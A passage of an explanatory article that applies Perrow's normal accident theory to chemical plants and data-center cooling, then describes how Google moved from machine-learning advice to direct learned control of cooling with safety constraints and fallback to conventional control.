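# Autonomous machine-learning control of data-center cooling and chemical plants: safety constraints, operator override and fallback

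## What is a normal accident, and how is an industrial plant controlled?

Automatic controllers regulate temperatures, pressures and flows in nearly every large industrial plant, and most follow rules that an engineer wrote. In recent years, some companies have given part of this work to machine learning, software that derives its decisions from data. Google has let such a system run the cooling of several data centers since 2018. A chemical plant in Japan has let one run a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points, since 2022. Neither deployment has had a publicly reported accident.

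Judging that record requires a theory of how accidents happen in complicated plants and an understanding of how people and machines control those plants. The theory comes from Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale. Perrow (2012) recalls in *Getting to Catastrophe* that he was asked in 1979 for a position paper on the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and that the paper grew into his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*.

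### System accidents and component failures

Perrow (2001) assumes in *Accidents, Normal* that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. There can be faults in the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or environment. Designers therefore add backups, buffers and alarms, which usually suffice. Occasionally, though, two or more failures, perhaps quite small ones, interact in a way that no designer or training course anticipated. The interaction gets past the safeguards and confuses the operators. If the plant also lacks slack, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow calls this a system accident, or normal accident. He thinks such accidents are rare, but calls them "normal" because the structure of the system makes them possible.

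Component failure accidents, which follow from the failure of one part or of parts linked in an expected sequence, are far more common. Perrow regards them as preventable, partly because engineers can look for them in advance. In a failure mode and effect analysis, for example, the analyst asks how each component could fail. This should catch a fair share of the accidents that begin with a single hardware fault, according to *Organisational Accidents and Resilience Organisations*, a review of accident theories from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. A plant with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures, but 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million possible triples. Nobody can review that many triples, and in some plants nobody could say how the failures in a given triple would affect one another.

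By Perrow's later definition, a normal accident is one in which failures cascade even though everyone tries very hard to play safe. He therefore excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blames on management. In his encyclopedia article, he also excludes the 1984 gas release at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, because it came from large, avoidable mistakes. He gives its death toll as 4,000 to 10,000.

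### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Two properties make a system prone to normal accidents. Interactive complexity is the degree to which a system's parts can affect one another in unplanned or hidden ways; a system without it is "linear". Tight coupling is a lack of slack, delay or substitutes, so a disturbance in one part spreads quickly to others. Perrow's book, as quoted in the web essay *When Accidents Are Normal*, describes it as "no slack or buffer or give between two items". Perrow lists features of each property.

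| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Parts close together | Parts spread out |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections |
| Interconnected subsystems | Separate subsystems |
| Few possible substitutions | Easy substitutions |
| Many feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Multiple controls that interact | Single-purpose, separate controls |
| Indirect information | Direct information |
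| Limited understanding of the process | Extensive understanding |

| Tightly coupled systems | Loosely coupled systems |
|---|---|
| No delay possible in processing | Delay possible |
| Fixed order of steps | Order can change |
| One way to reach the goal | Alternative ways |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | Slack available |
| Buffers and backups only where designers put them | Buffers and backups also turn up by luck |
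| Substitutes limited to those in the design | Substitutes also turn up by luck |

Some of these entries need a gloss. A common-mode connection exists where several parts depend on one thing, so that a single failure takes them all out; SINTEF's example is a power cut that disables several safety barriers together. Information is indirect when operators have to infer the state of the process from something else. Closeness matters because it creates links that nobody intended. Lake Peigneur drained away in seven hours after a lake, an oil rig and a mine interacted in ways that none of their operators understood, as Encyclopedia.com's entry *Normal Accidents* recounts. (Nobody died.)

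Plants often become more complex as they are made more efficient. A chemical plant may save fuel by using waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one, but this also means that a fault downstream can spread back upstream, through a path that an assembly line doesn't have.

The two properties vary independently. Perrow treats a dam as linear but tightly coupled, because people can easily see what has failed but can do little to stop the consequences. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because one dean can stand in for another and correcting a bad decision can wait. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and in Perrow's view so are chemical plants.

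A system can also change its position. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. SINTEF describes a change in the opposite direction, within a day, at the Snorre A oil platform off Norway. The planners had considered a well operation neither particularly complex nor dangerous, but the crew lost control of the well and gas came up through the sea. They needed the main power supply to pump heavy drilling mud into the well, but the platform had shut that supply down because it might ignite the gas. Supply vessels could not bring more mud for the same reason.

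Perrow argues that unexpected interactions call for decentralized decisions, because only the people close to the equipment can work out what is happening. He also argues that tight coupling calls for centralized decisions, because there is no time to improvise and only the top of the organization sees the whole system. A plant with both properties would need both arrangements, which Perrow doubts is possible. Researchers who study "high reliability organizations", which run hazardous operations with few accidents, disagree.

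The more damaging objection, also in SINTEF's review, is that "interactive complexity" and "tight coupling" are too vague to test. This seems fair, because placing a plant on Perrow's axes means judging it against a checklist, and two sensible engineers may disagree about the result. The checklist is still useful because each entry is something one can look for in a real plant.

### Three Mile Island

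The accident that started the theory began at about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, when the pumps that sent water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The steam generators carried heat away from the reactor, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should have. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open.

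According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the control-room instruments indicated that a valve was closed. The panel light gave only indirect information: it showed that the power used to open the valve had gone off. The operators did not know that cooling water was escaping through the open valve as steam.

The operators also made a second wrong inference. No instrument measured the height of the water above the reactor core, because in normal operation the vessel was always full. The operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the same circuit, and because that level was high, they assumed the core was covered. Emergency pumps were adding water and the pressurizer was at risk of filling completely, so the operators reduced the flow, as they had been trained to do. The core overheated and more than half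 of it melted. Perrow credits someone who came into the control room about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core. The NRC reports that the small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects.

Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before. The fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them on its own. He does not list them in the article, but they are most likely the loss of the feedwater pumps, closed valves on the emergency feedwater lines, the stuck relief valve and the misleading indicator. A week after the accident, NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) counted six "potential human, design and mechanical failures". Its count is probably higher because it includes human failures, while Perrow does not treat operators who followed their training as having failed.

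Three Mile Island is a doubtful example of a normal accident by Perrow's strict later definition, because he himself writes that the company running the plant did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. His answer is that an accident would have come eventually even if everyone had tried. The events of 1979 cannot settle that claim, since it is about a hypothetical plant where everyone did try. They do show that the accident developed through small faults, a wrong picture of the plant, and trained responses that made things worse.

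### What Perrow would do about it

Perrow argues that society should abandon, sharply scale back or completely redesign systems that are complex, tightly coupled and capable of catastrophe. The redesign would make their interactions more linear and their coupling looser. Jason Collins, in *Charles Perrow’s Normal Accidents*, reads Perrow as rejecting nuclear weapons and nuclear energy but accepting further tinkering with systems whose benefits are large enough.

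Redesign mostly means dividing a plant into modules with few connections between them, so that a failure in one module stays there and engineers can test each one separately. Perrow also makes more modest proposals, such as making operators pay the full cost of accidents and moving plants away from cities. For instance, he sees no engineering need to keep pools of spent fuel on top of reactors.

This list does not include adding more safeguards. Every backup and alarm is another part with its own connections. According to SINTEF, the safety systems in reactors add enough complexity to confuse the operators. This doesn't show that safeguards do more harm than good, and a plant without a relief valve would not be safer. But it does mean that the number of safeguards is not a measure of a plant's safety.

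The remedy also depends on how catastrophic an accident could be. Perrow's argument is not a reason to abandon a complex, tightly coupled system whose worst accident would only cost money.

### From the sensor to the PID loop

Large plants divide control among layers, each working on a different time scale. One example is the control of chilled-water temperature in a large cooling plant. A refrigeration machine called a chiller cools the water, and pumps send it through coils, where it absorbs heat from the building's air before returning to the chiller. The chiller transfers this heat to a second water circuit, which releases it outdoors through a cooling tower.

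*Baseline Control Systems in the Intelligent Building Agents Laboratory* (Pertzborn and Veronica, 2021) explains the bottom layers of control for AI researchers who have never worked with the equipment. It describes a laboratory at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that reproduces the cooling system of a large building. A control loop there has four parts: the process, a sensor that measures it, a controller, and an actuator, such as a valve or motor, that carries out the controller's command. The controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and corrects the difference. Engineers call this fast layer regulatory control.

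Its usual method is PID, short for proportional, integral and derivative. If e is the error, the difference between measurement and setpoint, the correction is

u = Kp × e + Ki × (sum of e over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

The proportional term reacts to the present error. If its gain Kp is too large, the temperature overshoots and may keep oscillating, and if Kp is too small, the response is sluggish. With the proportional term alone, the temperature can also settle at a constant distance from the setpoint. The integral term removes that offset because it sums the error over time, so even a small error adds up if it persists. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing, but it is so sensitive to measurement noise that heating and cooling engineers usually leave it out.

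As an invented example, suppose the setpoint is 7 °C, the water leaves the chiller at 8 °C, and the allowed setpoints span 10 degrees. Pertzborn and Veronica divide the error by that span, which gives e = 0.1. With Kp = 2, the proportional term is 0.2, so a chiller running at 50% of capacity goes to 70%. If the error stays at 0.1 for a minute, its sum over those 60 seconds reaches 6, and with Ki = 0.005 the integral term adds another three percentage points. The laboratory's controllers repeat this calculation every ten seconds. They also stop accumulating error when the actuator is near its limit. Otherwise the integral term would keep growing and hold the actuator there long after the need had passed.

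PID loops can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the chiller slowly loses refrigerant. The controller makes the compressor work harder, which keeps the water at 7 °C, so an operator who watches only the temperature sees nothing wrong until the compressor has no capacity left. SINTEF makes the general point that feedback controls can hide the conditions behind a fault while keeping the system stable.

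The loops also affect one another through the water and air they share. ASHRAE's *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and refrigeration engineers, describes what happens when a room gets warmer. A damper opens to admit more cool air, and the pressure in the duct falls. The fan controller then increases the airflow, the air leaving the coil warms, and the coil's valve opens. More water, or warmer water, returns to the chiller, whose controller raises its output to hold the setpoint. The chiller rejects more heat, and the cooling tower's fans speed up. Each controller responds only to its own measurement. Pertzborn and Veronica warn that engineers who add or modify one loop may have to retune others.

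### Who chooses the setpoint

Supervisory control, a slower layer than the PID loop, picks setpoints such as the 7 °C water temperature and decides which machines run. Picking a setpoint can involve a trade-off between machines. In Pertzborn and Veronica's example, the unit that cools the air may work best with water at 1.7 °C, while the chiller may work best producing it at 12.8 °C. A common measure of the whole system's efficiency is its coefficient of performance, the total cooling load divided by the total power consumed.

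Energy Code Ace, a guide to building energy rules, describes a simple supervisory rule that uses the positions of the coil valves to decide when the water temperature can change. If every valve is partly closed, the water is probably colder than it needs to be. But the guide recommends against changing the chilled-water setpoint where humidity matters, and a rule based only on valve positions and energy use would not account for humidity.

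Better optimization can save money. Pertzborn and Veronica cite a simulation of one day's operation in which cooperating software agents cut costs by 21% compared with a reference case without optimization. One simulated day is weak evidence, and the saving depends heavily on the reference case, but the result was enough to justify building the laboratory.

Model-predictive control (MPC) is a more advanced form of optimization that uses a model of the plant to predict what a sequence of commands would do over, say, the next few hours. The controller searches for the sequence that best meets its objective within the plant's limits, carries out only the first step, then measures again and makes a new plan. If a hot afternoon is forecast, it might chill extra water in the morning. In chemical plants, MPC commonly sits above the PID loops and adjusts many of their setpoints together.

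Such a plan has two kinds of limits, which offer very different assurance. An action constraint limits the command itself, such as requiring a setpoint between 6 and 10 °C. Software can check the command against this limit before sending it. An observation constraint limits a future measurement, such as the air temperature in a room an hour from now. The controller can only predict that measurement, so the protection depends on how accurate its model is.

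### Operators, alarms and the separate safety system

Operators supervise the automatic layers. The control system shows them live values and past trends, and it raises an alarm when a value leaves its normal range. Equipment from different parts of a building can share alarms through a common protocol, as ASHRAE's *Design and Application of Controls* notes. At Three Mile Island, about a hundred alarms sounded within minutes, but the operators could not tell from them which valve was open. Operators can usually override the automation by replacing its commands or stopping it.

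Hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system (SIS), which has its own sensors, logic and valves and brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. If the pressure in a distillation column climbs too high, for example, the SIS can shut off the steam that heats the column, whatever the ordinary controller is commanding. Engineers keep the SIS separate so that a fault in the control system cannot disable it as well. It is one of several protection layers, which are safeguards meant to stop an accident independently of one another. The chilled-water loop has a simpler safeguard. Ice can burst the chiller's tubes, so a cut-out stops the chiller when the water approaches freezing.

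### Where a learned controller fits in

A learned controller makes decisions using a model or policy fitted to data. It may be an MPC whose model came from plant records, or it may come from reinforcement learning, which trains software through the consequences of its actions. At each step, the software receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, which includes water temperatures, weather and the present load. It chooses an *action*, such as a new setpoint, and receives a number called the *reward*, which might be the negative of the energy used. The *policy* is the rule that links states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards, usually giving less weight to distant ones. Engineers often include a temperature limit in the reward as a penalty. The penalty discourages overheating but doesn't rule it out, so a limit that must hold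 has to be enforced elsewhere. Learning also requires trying actions whose results are uncertain, which can be expensive or dangerous on a working plant, so engineers often train the software on past records or in a simulator first.

The risk from a learned controller depends largely on which control layer it acts in. Pertzborn and Veronica put their software agents at the supervisory level and leave the local loops to PID. A learned controller at that level can choose a bad setpoint, and the PID loop will then hold the water at the wrong temperature. But an engineer can restrict the setpoint to a safe range, and as long as the PID loop works, the water will stay near that range whatever the software recommends. If the software crashes, the loop keeps holding the last setpoint.

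A learned controller that moves the valves directly replaces the PID loop, so it must react as fast as the loop did to every disturbance the loop used to absorb. Simple limits on valve position also protect less, because a valve may need to be almost shut at one moment and wide open at another, and hardly any position can be ruled out in advance. If the software stops, the valve stays where it was until a fallback controller, usually the old PID loop, takes over. The fallback has to start from the valve's current position, during whatever disturbance is under way.

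## Where do chemical plants and data-center cooling fall on Perrow's chart?

The harm a bad command can do also depends on the plant that receives it. Perrow plotted 23 kinds of technology and organization on a chart, with interactive complexity on one axis and coupling on the other. Chemical plants are in the complex, tightly coupled corner with nuclear plants, aircraft and space missions. Data-center cooling isn't on the chart, so its position is debatable.

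### Chemical plants

In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow bases his placement of chemical plants on their reuse of waste heat between stages. SINTEF explains that such connections are hard to reason about because a heat exchanger, which passes heat from one stream to another, can create a feedback loop. The loop may amplify or damp a disturbance, and several loops together may reverse it. An operator who cools one stage to stabilize the plant could, in principle, end up heating another.

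A plant can run continuously without being complex in Perrow's sense. He classes "some continuous processing", such as making drugs or bread, as tightly coupled but linear. Dough can't wait in an oven, but a fault in the oven doesn't disrupt the mixer. A chemical plant with a short, simple sequence and no heat recovery might belong in the same category.

A single position on the chart is also too coarse for a whole plant. In many reactors, the reaction gives off heat, which speeds it up further. If the cooling falls behind, the temperature climbs and the reactor can run away within minutes. At temperatures far above normal, side reactions that nobody has studied may begin. Such a reactor clearly belongs in the dangerous corner of Perrow's chart.

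A distillation column is a milder case. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom, the vapor rises, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid, part of which flows down the column again. Pressure, temperature and composition all affect one another, and operators often judge purity from temperature because laboratory samples take time. But engineers understand the physics well, and an ordinary column has no reaction that speeds up as it releases heat. Operators can also put a column on hold by taking off no product and returning all the condensed liquid to the top, as long as the condenser is working. If the cooling water fails and the steam stays on, the pressure rises and operators have little time to respond. The column's position on Perrow's chart therefore depends on what has failed and on how many heat exchangers connect it to neighboring equipment.

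A storage area looks like the safest part of the plant on both axes. If a tank between two units holds 500 cubic meters of liquid and the second unit uses 20 cubic meters an hour, the second unit can keep running for 25 hours after the first stops. The tank does very little, and another tank can often replace it.

Yet the gas released at Bhopal came from a storage tank. Water got into the tank and reacted with methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid used to make pesticides, turning a normally quiet part of the plant into a runaway reactor. SINTEF cites the organization theorist Karl Weick's argument that complexity and coupling change in this way during a crisis. Weick's example is the collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife airport in 1977, when crowding and poor visibility had left the air traffic controllers with much less slack than usual.

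Perrow doesn't count Bhopal as a system accident, because avoidable mistakes led to it. This makes his category awkward to apply, since the exclusion depends on how people behaved rather than on how the failures interacted. The same sequence of physical events at a careful company might have counted as a system accident. He says several other chemical accidents fit his definition, and that these caused deaths and damage but no catastrophe.

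### Data-center cooling, feature by feature

Perrow's checklist for complexity gives a mixed result for a large chilled-water system.

| Perrow's feature | Data-center cooling | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness of parts | Pipes and ducts join equipment that mostly stands apart | Linear |
| Common-mode connections | Chillers, pumps and controls share power supplies and weather | Complex |
| Links between subsystems | Many machines share the same water and air | Complex |
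| Substitutions | Spare chillers and pumps, sometimes another data center | Linear |
| Feedback loops | Many | Complex |
| Controls | Separate controllers affect one another through water and air | Complex |
| Information | Sensors measure temperatures directly | Mostly linear |
| Understanding | Extensive: the plant moves heat and has no chemical reactions | Linear |

The rows don't matter equally, so adding them up would be a mistake. Extensive understanding matters a lot, because engineers can simulate chilled water and air far more confidently than an unfamiliar side reaction. The common-mode connections also matter a lot, but in the opposite direction, and reports of actual failures describe them repeatedly.

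At Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), for example, one uninterruptible power supply, which bridges gaps in mains power, failed and shut down all the chillers and water pumps. Staff restored cooling but still listed the reason for the shutdown as an open question. In Frankfurt, according to Google Cloud (2024), an electrical arc in a power distribution unit also affected the cooling, and the temperature rose until some computers had to shut down.

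A failure in the Netherlands in July 2026 comes closer to Perrow's idea of a system accident. Google Cloud (2026) traces it to a three-millisecond drop in mains voltage, which knocked out the chillers' controller but did not cut power to the chillers. The controller then did not signal the water pumps to restart, and without flowing water the chillers shut down. A second source of cooling was unavailable because of construction work. Each of these events was small or already known to the staff, but together they left a hall of computers without cooling. Google's account attributes none of this to a learned controller.

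Direct measurements can also be misinterpreted. In October 2026, one of Google's London zones lost mains power while one of its two supply cables was disconnected for repairs. The control logic detected voltage on the supply side of the open breaker and did not start the generators. Staff then tried to transfer the load remotely, but the same reading blocked them, according to Google Cloud's *Multiple services were experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026). As with the valve light at Three Mile Island, a correct reading led to a wrong conclusion. The London incident was a power failure rather than a cooling failure, but cooling plants depend on similar logic.

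On this evidence, data-center cooling sits near the middle of the complexity axis. It is simpler than a plant with reactors and heat recovery, but its dependence on electricity makes it less linear than it looks on a piping diagram.

### How long before it is too hot?

Coupling is easier to put in numbers. If cooling stops completely, the time before a room becomes too hot is

t = C × ΔT / P

where C is the heat needed to warm the room's contents by one degree, ΔT is the temperature rise the equipment can tolerate, and P is the heat the computers give off.

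In a hall with a load of 1 MW and 1,000 cubic meters of air, the air weighs about 1,200 kg, and warming it by 1 K (1 °C) takes about 1.2 MJ. One megawatt supplies 1 MJ a second, so without cooling the air would warm by about 0.8 K a second, or 10 K in 12 seconds, which is too fast for any operator to do anything useful.

The servers and the building absorb heat too. If the hall has 100 racks weighing a tonne each, and warming a kilogram of rack by 1 K takes about 0.5 kJ, the racks would absorb 50 MJ for each degree. That would extend the 12 seconds to about eight minutes if the metal warmed as fast as the air. In practice the metal lags behind, which shortens the time, though the walls and floors add some back.

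Water adds much more. A 50-cubic-meter store would fit in a cube less than four meters on a side. Warming it by 10 K takes about 2,100 MJ, so it could absorb the whole 1 MW load for about 35 minutes. A controller that saved energy by keeping the store 3 K warmer would cut that to about 25 minutes.

Dense computing shortens the time margin calculated with the same formula. Racks of AI processors draw far more power than ordinary racks, and in many of them liquid carries heat directly from the chips. If the load in the example rose to 5 MW and nothing else changed, the water store would last seven minutes. A single 100 kW rack with 100 liters of water in its own cooling loop would warm that water by 10 K in about 42 seconds. These figures are illustrative, and a larger store could restore the lost time. Liquid cooling still needs a reserve because the liquid in the pipes provides only a small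 one.

In the Dutch failure, the hall reached 44 °C about two hours and five minutes after the chiller controller failed. If it started at 24 °C, it warmed by one degree every six minutes or so, around 300 times slower than the calculation for air alone. The comparison is rough because Google doesn't give the starting temperature or the heat load, and some machines shut down as the hall warmed, but it suggests that the 12-second figure is far too short for a real hall.

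The average temperature of a hall can also be misleading, because some equipment can overheat well before the hall as a whole does. In that hall, network switches triggered alerts above 60 °C after 41 minutes. Six groups of storage machines shut themselves down after 68 minutes, almost an hour before the hall crossed its limit.

Stored water would not have helped at first, because the pumps had stopped. Staff had to switch them from automatic to manual operation to restart the flow. The 35 minutes in the example therefore depend on the pumps having power and a controller that restarts them.

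Still, the calculation supports a criticism of Perrow by Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argue that he is too pessimistic because redundancy (spare equipment and backups) is the only engineering remedy he considers. Engineers can also decouple or simplify a system, often at lower cost and without adding complexity. The criticism is a little unfair to Perrow, who recommends looser coupling himself, but they are right that coupling is partly a design choice. Two data centers with identical chillers can have very different margins because one has a bigger tank.

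### London and Aurora

Two large cooling failures give some idea of how this works in practice, though no learned controller appears in the public accounts of their causes.

The first was in London on July 19, 2022, during extreme heat. Engineers received an alert about two cooling systems at 2:33 p.m. An hour and a half later, partly to reduce the heat in the data center, Google began stopping virtual machines that customers rent cheaply because they may be interrupted. It stopped 42% of them across the London region. This wasn't enough, and three and a half hours after the alert, the engineers powered down the data center. They repaired the cooling about four hours later, according to Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022).

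The operators had hours rather than seconds to respond, and they could reduce the load as well as repair the cooling. Few chemical reactors offer both. But Google doesn't say how much cooling remained during those hours, so we can't tell how long the hall would have lasted without any. The redundant systems also failed together. Hot weather is an obvious common cause, since it makes every chiller work harder at once, but Google had not finished analyzing the cooling failure when it published the report.

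The cooling failure was fairly ordinary, but it spread through a much more complex system of computers, where the interactions were more surprising. While responding, Google accidentally routed internal traffic away from all three London zones instead of just the overheating one, and took six hours to correct the mistake. Some storage services keep copies of data in several zones to survive the loss of one, but the routing change left them unable to reach any copy of some files. An old rule for placing data, still in use only in London, had also made three storage clusters vulnerable to trouble in a single data center.

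The second failure was in Aurora, Illinois, in a data center that CyrusOne runs for CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. CyrusOne says that staff and contractors did not follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, which overloaded the cooling system. CME adds, in Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), that the first repair attempts made things worse and eventually led several chillers to fail. Trading stopped for more than ten hours.

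There was again plenty of warning. CyrusOne first told clients about problems at 4:19 a.m. Central time on November 27, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME's notice that it had halted its markets went out at 9:41 p.m. Eastern time, more than 16 hours later, as Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025) report. CME also had a backup site near New York but chose not to move there because the information it had pointed to a short outage. That forecast was wrong, and it kept CME from using the slack the system had in both time and equipment.

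A skipped procedure makes this look like a component failure accident, and Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* classes it as a "Mechanical and Thermal Single-Point Failure". But the repairs did harm, which suggests something more complicated, as at Three Mile Island, where the operators' response also made the accident worse. Both companies had an interest in how the public understood the event, and CyrusOne's root-cause analysis is confidential. Perrow warns in *Accidents, Normal* that companies tend to blame operators first, because better training is then a sufficient remedy. CyrusOne promised more training but also installed "additional redundancy to the cooling systems" (Insurance Journal, 2025), which suggests that it saw a weakness in the plant as well as in its staff.

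Another data center can act as a substitute, within limits. When part of an Amazon site in Virginia overheated in May 2026, the company moved traffic for most services to other zones, according to CNA's *Amazon reports cloud outage at North Virginia data center*. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase still had trading problems. In the London power failure of October 2026, work moved out of the zone that lost power and overloaded the neighboring ones. Spare capacity elsewhere loosens the coupling only if there is enough of it, because otherwise the transfer spreads the disturbance.

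These cases put data-center cooling below a chemical reactor on the coupling axis. Operators often have hours to respond to a partial failure, but they can have much less time after a complete loss of water flow, especially in a dense hall with no stored water. In that situation, cooling is closer to Perrow's tightly coupled cases.

### How firm are these positions?

Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, would probably give placements on Perrow's chart little weight. Like other critics, he calls Perrow's concepts "ill-defined". He also thinks the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents and has little relevance for policy. SINTEF lists a related objection, that interactive complexity is hard to measure and therefore hard to monitor.

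Perrow replies that researchers have begun to measure complexity and coupling. He cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that, in his view, developed workable measures of both for chemical plants and supported his theory. Perrow is not a neutral judge of a study that supports him, and a measure designed for refineries may not work for chillers. But the study does count against the claim that complexity and coupling can't be measured at all.

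For cooling, the objection has a fairly good answer on coupling. The time margin measures it in minutes, and two engineers with the same data should get similar results. Complexity is harder to measure. Engineers can switch off one power supply at a time and see what else stops, which might have revealed the common connection at Brookhaven. But they can't test every combination of a voltage dip, a controller fault and a closed-off backup, so cooling's position on the complexity axis remains a judgment.

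Dulac and colleagues argue that tight coupling itself produces interactive complexity, because a change in one part quickly reaches many others. If so, the two axes are not independent. Perrow's example of a dam, which is tightly coupled but easy to understand, shows that tight coupling doesn't always produce complexity. In a data center, though, the shared power supply contributes to both.

### The worst outcome

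Perrow treats the severity of a possible accident separately from the chart's two axes. By catastrophic potential, he means the potential to kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas.

Perrow also thinks catastrophes are hard to produce, even in chemical plants. They require a large volume of toxic or explosive material, and either wind blowing toward people or a spark. People must also live nearby, in houses that let the gas in, with no warning or knowledge of the danger, and the emergency response must be inadequate. Perrow cites a US government count of 17 releases in 20 years that had the catastrophic potential of Bhopal but lacked the other conditions. Because the chemical plant at Flixborough, England, exploded on a Saturday in 1974, few workers were on site and many residents of the nearby town were out shopping.

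A chemical plant's good safety record can therefore be due partly to the weather and the day of the week, and an accident with few victims may have come close to being much worse.

A data-center cooling system lacks the first condition, since it mostly contains water and air. Its failures interrupt service, damage equipment and lose money. The London failure of 2022 shut down about 35% of the virtual machines in one zone, and the Aurora failure stopped trading from Tokyo to London. After Aurora, Goldman Sachs paused a planned $1.3 billion bond sale for CyrusOne. People could still be harmed if a hospital or an emergency service depended on the computers and had no backup. The cooling operator doesn't control those users' backup arrangements.

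The difference also affects which remedies are available. A bigger tank of water gives a data center more time and adds almost no danger, while a bigger tank of a toxic intermediate gives a chemical plant more time but increases the amount that can escape. Replacing the toxic material with a harmless one may do more for the plant's safety than any buffer. Dulac and colleagues rank this kind of substitution among the most effective safety measures, and redundancy and protection systems among the least effective.

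## How did Google hand its cooling to a learned controller, and within what limits?

A cooling failure in a data center mostly costs money, so cooling is one of the safer places to let a learned controller act. Google first built a model that predicted how efficiently a data center would run, then a system that advised operators, and finally one that changes the settings itself.

### From prediction to advice

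Jim Gao, an engineer on Google's data-center team, took the first step. *Better data centers through machine learning* (Kava, 2014) describes his work as a "20 percent project", Google's name for work outside an employee's official job.

In *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, Gao set out to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy a whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.12 means that cooling, electrical losses and other overhead add 12% to the computers' consumption. Gao reports that Google's average PUE fell from 1.21 in 2008 to 1.12 in 2013, but that progress had slowed.

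His model was a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers that a computer fits to data. It had 19 inputs, including the computers' load, the weather, several setpoints, and the number of chillers and cooling towers running. Gao fitted it to part of the data, which had been recorded every five minutes for about two years. On records he held back for testing, its PUE predictions were off by 0.004 on average.

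Kava calls this 99.6% accuracy, but that figure makes the predictions seem better than they are. PUE can't fall below 1, so only the overhead above 1 needs predicting, and at a PUE of 1.1 an error of 0.004 is 4% of that overhead. Gao also shuffled the records before dividing them into training and test sets, so most test records came from within five minutes of a training record. The test therefore shows how well the network fills small gaps in familiar conditions, but gives little evidence of how it would perform in an unusually hot summer. Gao warns that accuracy may drop where data are scarce, and the errors did grow at PUEs above 1.14.

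Operators could use the model to test a change before making it. In one case, it predicted that a higher setpoint for the cooling-tower water would reduce PUE by about 0.005, hardly more than the model's average error. Google then ran a data center for three weeks with the water to the server floor 3 °F warmer. PUE fell as predicted, but only while the plant was running without chillers. In another case, electrical work required Google to move about 40% of a site's server traffic elsewhere for several days. Staff used simulations and their own knowledge of the plant to find settings that cut PUE by about 0.02. In both cases people made the changes, and Gao left them to judge whether a prediction was reasonable.

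Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then joined the project. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes three ensembles, each a group of neural networks that separately predict the same thing. One ensemble predicted future average PUE. The other two predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could reject advice that would take the data center outside its limits.

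*Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a patent that DeepMind filed in January 2017, describes how the software assembles many combinations of settings, such as cooling-tower setpoints, pump speeds and the number of cooling units running. It discards any combination that the networks predict will break a limit, then ranks the rest by predicted efficiency. It can show the best combination to a person or send it straight to the control system. In the 2016 system, operators reviewed the recommendations and carried them out themselves.

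### Why the operators asked for direct control

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned from the advice, among other things, to spread the cooling load across more equipment. Gao had already explained that this saves energy in cooling towers because the power a fan draws rises with roughly the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed but together draw a quarter of the power. The same practice can waste energy with chillers, which run less efficiently at low load.

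But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. The direct-control system makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and few operators would want to enter and double-check that many changes.

Google announced direct control in August 2018, although its chart of the results begins in September 2017. Before the change, operators carried out the system's recommendations themselves and could ignore any that looked wrong. Under direct control, either software had to catch a bad command before it took effect, or someone had to notice the consequences.

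### One five-minute cycle

At the start of each cycle, the system takes a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors and sends it to Google's cloud. Neural networks there predict how different actions would affect energy use and temperatures. Possible actions might include running three cooling towers with slow fans instead of two with fast ones, or changing the tower-water setpoint. Gamble and Gao put the number of possible actions in the billions.

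The software discards actions that it has little confidence in or that would violate a safety constraint. It picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it back to the data center. The local control system checks the command against its own constraints and then carries it out. The next snapshot, five minutes later, records the result.

A patent application by Gao, Gamble and colleagues (2022), *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems for Industrial Facilities*, describes what the local check could involve. The application goes back to April 2017, and its inventors include members of the 2018 team. The local controller can check that each setting is within an acceptable range, is not changing too fast and has not been swinging back and forth. If the tower-water setpoint went from 16 °C to 22 °C, then to 15 °C and 23 °C, every value might be within range,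 but the pattern would suggest that the model had become unstable. The controller can also reject a command if a sensor reading is outside its acceptable range. When it rejects a command, it can return the plant to a default control system, which may be a set of conventional rules. Google may not have used every check in the application.

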